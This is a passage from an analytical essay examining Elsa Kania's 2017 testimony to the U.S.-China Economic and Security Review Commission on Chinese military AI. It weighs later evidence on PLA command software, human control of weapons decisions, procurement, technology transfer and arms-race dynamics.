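
Command had the strongest official backing of any application, because the Joint Staff Department had asked for it. As an example of progress, Kania cited Liu Zhong of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who had worked since 2006 on software to speed up planning and decisions. One writer called his team's joint command system an "external brain" for commanders. According to Chinese media, the team had finished the system by December 2015 and the PLA had issued it to units.

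Kania inferred from this that the PLA "may already have achieved significant progress", though she admitted that she had no details of what the system could do. If the reports are right, the software existed and the PLA had accepted it, but it may not have used AI, since a program can draw maps, check timetables and pass on orders without it. Her sources for Liu's work were mostly admiring profiles that state media published within a few days of one another.

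She also pointed to the PLA's study of Deep Green, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its designers wanted software that would generate options for a commander, simulate how each might unfold and revise its forecasts during the battle. Hu lectured on Deep Green in July 2016 and co-wrote a technical article that December. His work shows that PLA experts understood the problem in detail, but not that they had solved it.

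Far more evidence is available now, though much of it is of the same kind. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, and to combine intelligence from several sources about one location. One request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The researchers could not tell which projects had worked or entered use. Reuters, which reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, likewise could not establish whether all the products had been built.

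Language models, which Kania did not discuss in 2017, are now part of this effort. Some of the requests were for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Defense One (2025) described "Aiwu LLM+", a system that combines language models with data analysis and a virtual assistant to help plan tasks inside command systems. It came from a university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the CMC, so it shows what Chinese military engineers are building but not whether PLA headquarters use it.

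China last fought a major war in 1979, and *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the American think tank FPRI, describes wargaming and predictive software as a substitute for combat experience. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This could easily go wrong, because inexperienced officers are also less able to notice when the software's advice is bad.

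### The battlefield singularity

The one signed article behind Kania's "battlefield singularity" was Chen Hanghui's, from March 2016. The reasoning about commanders who cannot keep up works like a queue. If λ decisions arrive each minute and a commander can review μ of them, then whenever λ is larger than μ the backlog after *t* minutes is

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

If twenty decisions arrive each minute and people review six, 140 are waiting after ten minutes, and it is already too late for most of them to be useful. A side that lets machines decide avoids this delay, which pressures its opponent to do the same.

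Warships have faced this problem on a small scale for decades, and some of their guns can engage incoming missiles automatically. Chen more boldly suggested that it would spread to the command of whole operations. Even there, a commander can keep some control by setting limits in advance and letting machines act within them, or by supervising and stepping in when something looks wrong. People often call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person approves each action, or "out of the loop" altogether.

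Dennis Shea, the Commission's vice chairman, asked Kania whether the Chinese shared American ethical concerns about letting machines choose targets. She mentioned the singularity and wondered whether the PLA "might be more willing to take humans out of the loop" than the United States, but said it was "probably too early to say". Shea suggested that Americans had thought more about the ethics and the Chinese more about the practical side, and Kania agreed that this seemed true "at this point".

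### Who decides?

Her caution has held up better than that contrast. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number that explicitly left final authority or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. These articles argued, on ethical as much as practical grounds, that only a person can bear responsibility for war. The rise is less striking than it looks, because articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The newspaper has kept repeating this position as its coverage of AI has grown.

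Lim counted keywords in an official newspaper, so the figures show what the PLA is willing to endorse in public, not what its officers believe or what its software does. A rule that a human must decide also guarantees little if that person approves every suggestion within two seconds.

Other evidence mostly supports this view. Stephen Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that researchers at the PLA's National Defence University had built a "virtual commander" to lead simulated wars, but confined it to a laboratory. Chen wrote that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's position on other weapons is less restrictive. At United Nations talks in 2018, China defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition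 would exclude most weapons anyone is likely to build. One condition was that nobody could stop the system once it had started.

According to Сизов, Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that AI should automate decisions in real time. Other scholars in the same issue wanted people and machines to decide together.

The fear behind the singularity is still current. In November 2026, DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* described *PLA Daily* writers who thought drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command. The writers cited Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield system. American analysts quoted in the article doubted that the Party would let officers decide for themselves. Ten years after Chen Hanghui's article, one answer under discussion was to trust junior officers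 more. Party leaders who insist on approving everything may also refuse to delegate to software, or they may prefer software to officers they distrust.

### Doubts inside China

Chinese experts are also less confident about the technology than the slogans suggest. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* records their worries about keeping networks secure, maintaining communications in a major war and building AI that soldiers can trust. The American military has similar problems. The Chinese experts also complained about poor collection and management of military data, inadequate high-end sensors, and weak standards and testing, which may be problems especially for the PLA.

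Purges of senior officers may worsen the PLA's data problem. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which had called for intelligentized command in 2016. Lim reports that Liu's post was still vacant in August. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what their leaders want to hear, and that false reports of readiness will then distort the software's output as well. *PLA Daily* has published some 340 articles linking AI to data quality or training data, but Lim found none that connected bad data to the purges.

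Lim's argument is a reasonable inference, but no one outside the PLA can yet measure the damage. It applies mainly to systems that depend on what people report, such as software that assesses unit readiness or supplies. A missile seeker or drone that learns from radar and camera images is much less affected. The PLA may therefore find it easier to get useful AI into its weapons than into its headquarters, where the Joint Staff Department wanted it.

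## Use of the testimony in US policy and later research

Kania ended her written statement with five recommendations to Congress. She asked it to support extensive monitoring of Chinese drones and military AI, if necessary by making both a higher priority for intelligence agencies. She wanted steady research funding for the technologies of the Third Offset, even when the armed forces also needed money for current readiness. She asked for better protection against theft, with more caution about Chinese investment in American technology and Chinese partnerships with American companies. Her last two recommendations were for stronger defences against Chinese drones and for American drones that were harder to jam.

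Kania's proposed defences included electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons, partly to counter swarms. A jammer or a wide microwave beam may disable many drones at once, while a gun engages one at a time. But jamming is much less useful against drones that need few instructions, and Kania thought the PLA might move towards such drones faster than the United States. If she was right, the case for directed energy is stronger than the case for jamming.

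### Why AI would not give an enduring advantage

Kania made the research recommendation because she did not expect the United States to have an uncontested lead in AI, as it had at first in the precision weapons and stealth of the previous offset. She reasoned that private companies were doing much of the leading AI research, the results had both civilian and military uses, and governments could not easily stop them from spreading. China also had the companies and researchers to use them. She told the commissioners that the Chinese government had that week approved a national laboratory for deep learning, to be led by the internet company Baidu. Since the PLA might "mimic, match, or even exceed" American advances, she concluded that relying on AI and unmanned systems would not bring "an enduring advantage" (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission).

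This is a good argument about ideas, but a military advantage also depends on how quickly each side can put an idea to use. Let *L* be the time an American technique takes to reach China, and let *C* and *U* be the times that the PLA and the American forces then need to field it. The American lead lasts for

$$A = L + C - U$$

If a technique reaches China in six months and the PLA then needs five years to field it while the United States needs three, the US lead is two and a half years, mostly because the PLA is slower to field it. If the PLA needs only two years, it fields the technique six months before the United States does. Fast diffusion reduces *L* but doesn't change the other two terms. Kania saw this at least in outline, saying that the outcome would also depend on how each side put the technology into operation, which was a matter of talent, creativity and new ways of fighting.

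Harrison gave a reason why following might even be easier than leading. The leading country pays for the slow, expensive work of finding out what is possible, and the countries behind it can learn from the results.

Larry Wortzel asked how the United States should decide where not to compete if a strong competitor is working in the same fields. Kania answered that AI would be critical to future warfare, so the lack of a lasting advantage was "a reason to redouble our efforts". Her reasoning is consistent, because a country may have to spend heavily just to avoid falling behind. But it would justify almost any level of spending, and it didn't help Wortzel choose between projects. He also asked how the government could restrict knowledge-based industries as it already restricted defence exports, but none of the three witnesses answered that question.

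### The evidence on technology transfer

Kania's best-documented example was a criminal case. In April 2016 the Justice Department charged a Florida woman with conspiring to illegally export underwater vehicle parts to Harbin Engineering University, the maker of the PLA navy's Zhishui. The indictment was an allegation, but it identified the goods and the recipient. Kania also cited a 2013 *New York Times* report that hackers linked to the PLA's General Staff had targeted drone designs at American defence contractors.

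Another of her examples was much weaker. In 2012, Chinese officers and aviation experts reportedly went to inspect an American RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down intact in Iran. Her source for the visit was a website about Chinese weapons. She added that photographs of an unidentified Chinese drone "happen to resemble" the RQ-170. The photographs are weak evidence of copying, because designers of stealthy aircraft tend to arrive at similar shapes.

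All of this concerned vehicles, while her evidence on AI described ordinary commercial activity. Baidu had opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley under the AI scientist Andrew Ng, hired the former Microsoft executive Qi Lu, and joined the chipmaker Nvidia in building a platform for self-driving cars. Microsoft was working on AI with Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company believed to have close ties to the government. Kania claimed only that the PLA could benefit from these arrangements, and did not show that it had.

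She also warned that Chinese companies might put what they learned from foreign partners to military use, citing an article about Google's investment in Mobvoi, a Chinese start-up. Her recommendation to screen Chinese investment in the United States more closely would not have covered that deal, which was an American investment in China. The US government did not begin restricting American investment in Chinese AI until January 2025.

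Kania's claim that AI is hard to contain is in some tension with her request for tighter protection, but the two are compatible if protection is meant to slow China down. Preventing the theft of a drone design, or of the parts for an underwater vehicle, may delay a programme by years. Published research is much harder to contain, and a company can hire an experienced engineer without stealing anything.

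Commissioner Jonathan Stivers asked Kania whether Microsoft should be in partnerships of this kind, which he described as being with both Baidu and Qihoo 360. Her written statement had listed Qihoo 360 as Microsoft's partner and Nvidia as Baidu's, but she did not correct him. She said that such work could benefit both sides, that she did not have the expertise to advise Microsoft, and that companies should know the risks and guard against theft. When Stivers suggested that she saw "strong negative consequences", she spoke only of "certain risks". She pointed out that a Chinese company could say the same about American advances, since from China's perspective the United States also mixed civilian and military work (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission).

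Harrison proposed steering cooperation towards fields with few military uses, such as human spaceflight. Kania replied that the boundary between civilian and military uses was especially blurred in AI. Her point is a difficulty for any policy that sorts safe projects from dangerous ones, though it doesn't help a company decide which projects to refuse.

### What reached the Commission's reports

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held the hearing partly to gather material for its annual report, so some overlap with Kania's testimony is to be expected. Its *2017 Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2017) mentions Chinese research on "AI-equipped cruise missiles, autonomous vehicles, and drone swarms", all of which Kania had covered, but it does not name a witness for the passage. The Commission was more cautious than Kania about the overall balance. It judged that the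 United States still appeared to lead in developing most of the advanced weapons discussed in the summary, though China probably had the knowledge, components and skills to succeed.

The Commission went further than Kania on civilian AI. She had written that China could keep pace with the United States and might overtake it. In its summary, the Commission declared China, led by Baidu, already "on par with the United States". It classed AI as a close competition and put China ahead in commercial drones. The Commission attributed its ranking of technologies to a different hearing from Kania's, held in March 2017, and to contracted research, consultations with officials and open sources.

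*China's Advanced Weapons Systems*, which the publisher Jane's prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, came out in May 2018 and was the next document to strongly resemble her testimony. It covered five classes of weapon, including unmanned systems, as well as military uses of AI. According to the Washington Free Beacon, it described a Chinese shift from "informatized" to "intelligentized" arms, terms that both Kania and the PLA use. It also quoted a Chinese military strategy from 2013, the year of the textbook from which Kania took the phrase "unmanned, intangible, silent warfare". Analysts who read the same Chinese books often use the same words, so the resemblance does not show that the study drew on her testimony.

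The Commission had received some of Kania's advice before she testified. Ray, another witness, drew on a study of Chinese robotics that he and his colleagues had published for the Commission in October 2016, four months before her testimony. Robohub's *Report examines China’s expansion into unmanned industrial, service, and military robotics systems*, which seems to describe the same study, includes a recommendation that the government monitor Chinese advances in unmanned systems. Kania added AI and much more detail about China to this advice.

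Citations of Kania also need care because she is cited for several kinds of work. In testimony to the Commission, Allen (2023) credits her in a footnote as one of five translators of a speech by Xi Jinping. This shows that her translations are useful, but it isn't evidence for or against her 2017 claims.

Legislation is even harder to trace to one person. In August 2018 Congress tightened the screening of foreign investment, much as Kania had recommended. But a Pentagon study of Chinese investment in American start-ups was already circulating in the spring of 2017, and several legislators had their own reasons to act, so the law's similarity to her advice does not show that she influenced it. Showing that would require a staff memo, a legislator's account or a clause that followed her wording.

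The Commission invited Kania back in 2019 and again in April 2023, which is the best evidence that it valued her. In 2023 it listed her as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023). She had published much more by then, so the invitations reflect her later work at least as much as her first appearance.

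Kania's request for more monitoring is still relevant. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told the Commission that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". A later witness, Cheung, in *The PRC’s Robotics Industry*, called for a dedicated open-source intelligence agency, defences against swarms and steps to prevent technology transfer. These proposals closely resemble Kania's, which suggests that the problems had persisted, however Congress had responded to her recommendations.

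### How Kania revised her account

In a note to her 2017 statement, Kania called her work on military AI "an initial review" and said that her analysis was continuing. Nine months later CNAS published *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), her full report on China's strategy for military AI. By then China had released its national AI plan, which gave her a firmer basis for describing the government's ambitions. The title came from an idea for which she had cited only one signed article in February. It made the idea famous but was not further evidence that the PLA had adopted it.

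In 2017 Kania had mostly asked whether China could obtain the technology, but when she returned to the Commission in June 2019, she put more stress on talent, data and organization. Weaknesses in these areas are obstacles to using the technology, and they belong to *C* in the formula above. An army can have excellent software and still lack the clean data to train it or officers who can question its output.

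In her 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Kania described Chinese progress more modestly. She wrote that the weapons China advertised as autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles, and that their sophistication was difficult to evaluate. This account of gradual progress fits the record better than one of a sudden break. It doesn't rule out a later transformation, but it gives no reason to think that one had already begun.

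In a 2021 article for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Kania said that her understanding of intelligentization had evolved since February 2017. Some of that change must reflect changes in the subject itself, because when she first testified, Xi had not yet used the term at a Party congress and PLA writers were still arguing about what it should mean. Later researchers who quote her 2017 account as her settled view are therefore citing an early version of it.

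### Testing her claims against other evidence

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's 2021 study for CNA surveyed 52 Chinese articles on intelligent warfare. Surveying a defined set of articles is better than picking out striking commentaries because it can reveal disagreement as well as enthusiasm. The disagreement the study found makes Kania's habitual phrase "the PLA expects" harder to justify. But the study used the same general kind of source as she did, so while it can correct her reading of the debate, it can't show whether the PLA was building anything.

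Unsettled terminology is also weaker evidence of inactivity than it may seem. American forces were developing AI before the US government had an official definition of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* noted in November 2019 that there was still no such definition, although Congress had told the Pentagon to produce one by that August.

Procurement records come closer to an independent test, since they show what an organization requested or paid for. In a 2021 study, CSET researchers examined 343 AI contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2020. They identified 273 suppliers, most of them private companies rather than state-owned defence firms, and estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The predominance of private suppliers supports Kania's expectation that military-civil fusion would widen the PLA's choice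 of suppliers. Her worry about commercial partnerships also had a practical basis, because only 22 of the suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists, and an American company that checked those lists could still sell to a PLA supplier.

CSET's newer study of contracts from 2023 and 2024 supports a narrower version of the claim. Assuming each contract had a single winner, the 338 organizations that won more than once took 57% of the contracts, an average of nearly five each. The other 1,222 won one each. Kania was right that civilian companies would gain access to military contracts, but she said little about how hard it might be for them to become regular suppliers.

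The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied in 2026 offer the strongest support for Kania's choice of topics, because the PLA was asking for work on swarms, missiles and command software, all of which she had picked out in 2017. The requests' small budgets and short deadlines are evidence against reading her testimony to mean that the transformation was already well under way.

The PLA can leave its most sensitive projects out of public procurement notices, so the data probably overstate the share of routine software and understate that of advanced weapons. The data also can't settle Kania's claim about the character of future war. A thousand contracts for better target recognition would be equally consistent with a revolution in warfare and with the PLA doing what it already does a little faster.

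### Does this kind of analysis feed an arms race?

Critics of the "AI arms race" argue that American analysts gather the most ambitious Chinese statements, Washington treats them as plans, and the resulting American programmes alarm Beijing. Kania's evidence shows how such a loop might work. PLA writers had paid more attention to AI after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset, and they had studied the American Deep Green programme closely. She reported this interest to Congress and recommended that it sustain funding for Third Offset technologies.

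A simple model shows what a mistaken estimate could do. Suppose that each country spends one unit on military AI regardless, plus half of what it believes the other spends. China sees American spending correctly, but the United States multiplies China's true spending by *k*. American spending *x* and Chinese spending *y* then settle where

$$x = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}ky, \qquad y = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x$$

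With accurate estimates, *k* is 1 and both countries spend 2 units. If the United States overestimates China by half, it spends 2.8 and China responds by spending 2.4. China's real effort has then risen by 20% because of the American mistake, and an analyst who looks again will find some of the growth that the first estimate had wrongly reported. If the United States instead underestimates China, with *k* at one half, it spends about 1.4 units and China about 1.7, which leaves it spending less than China. These numbers are invented, and real budgets respond to much else, but they show why it is unsafe to assume by default that the threat is either large or small.

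The criticism applies more to how others used such research than to Kania's own conclusions. In a 2018 article for Defense One, she argued that the pursuit of AI was more than an arms race because the technology has so many uses outside weapons. At the hearing, she had declined to condemn Microsoft when invited to, and had said it was too early to know whether the PLA would remove people from decisions. But she chose "battlefield singularity" as a title, and officials in a hurry are more likely to remember that phrase than the caveats around it.

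The loop also explains only part of Chinese behaviour. American policy may have sped up the PLA's work on military AI, but China had its own reasons to want it. Chinese engineers were writing about "intelligentized" missiles in 2004, ten years before the Third Offset, and AlphaGo would have impressed PLA officers whatever the Pentagon had announced.

The objection applies more to some of Kania's recommendations than to others. More research money could provoke a response even if it went to sensible projects. Hardening American drones against jamming is less provocative, because it protects equipment without giving it a new way to attack. Monitoring is the easiest to defend, since better information can lower an estimate as well as raise it. The procurement studies did both, confirming that the PLA wanted AI for a wide range of tasks but finding that many of its projects were small.
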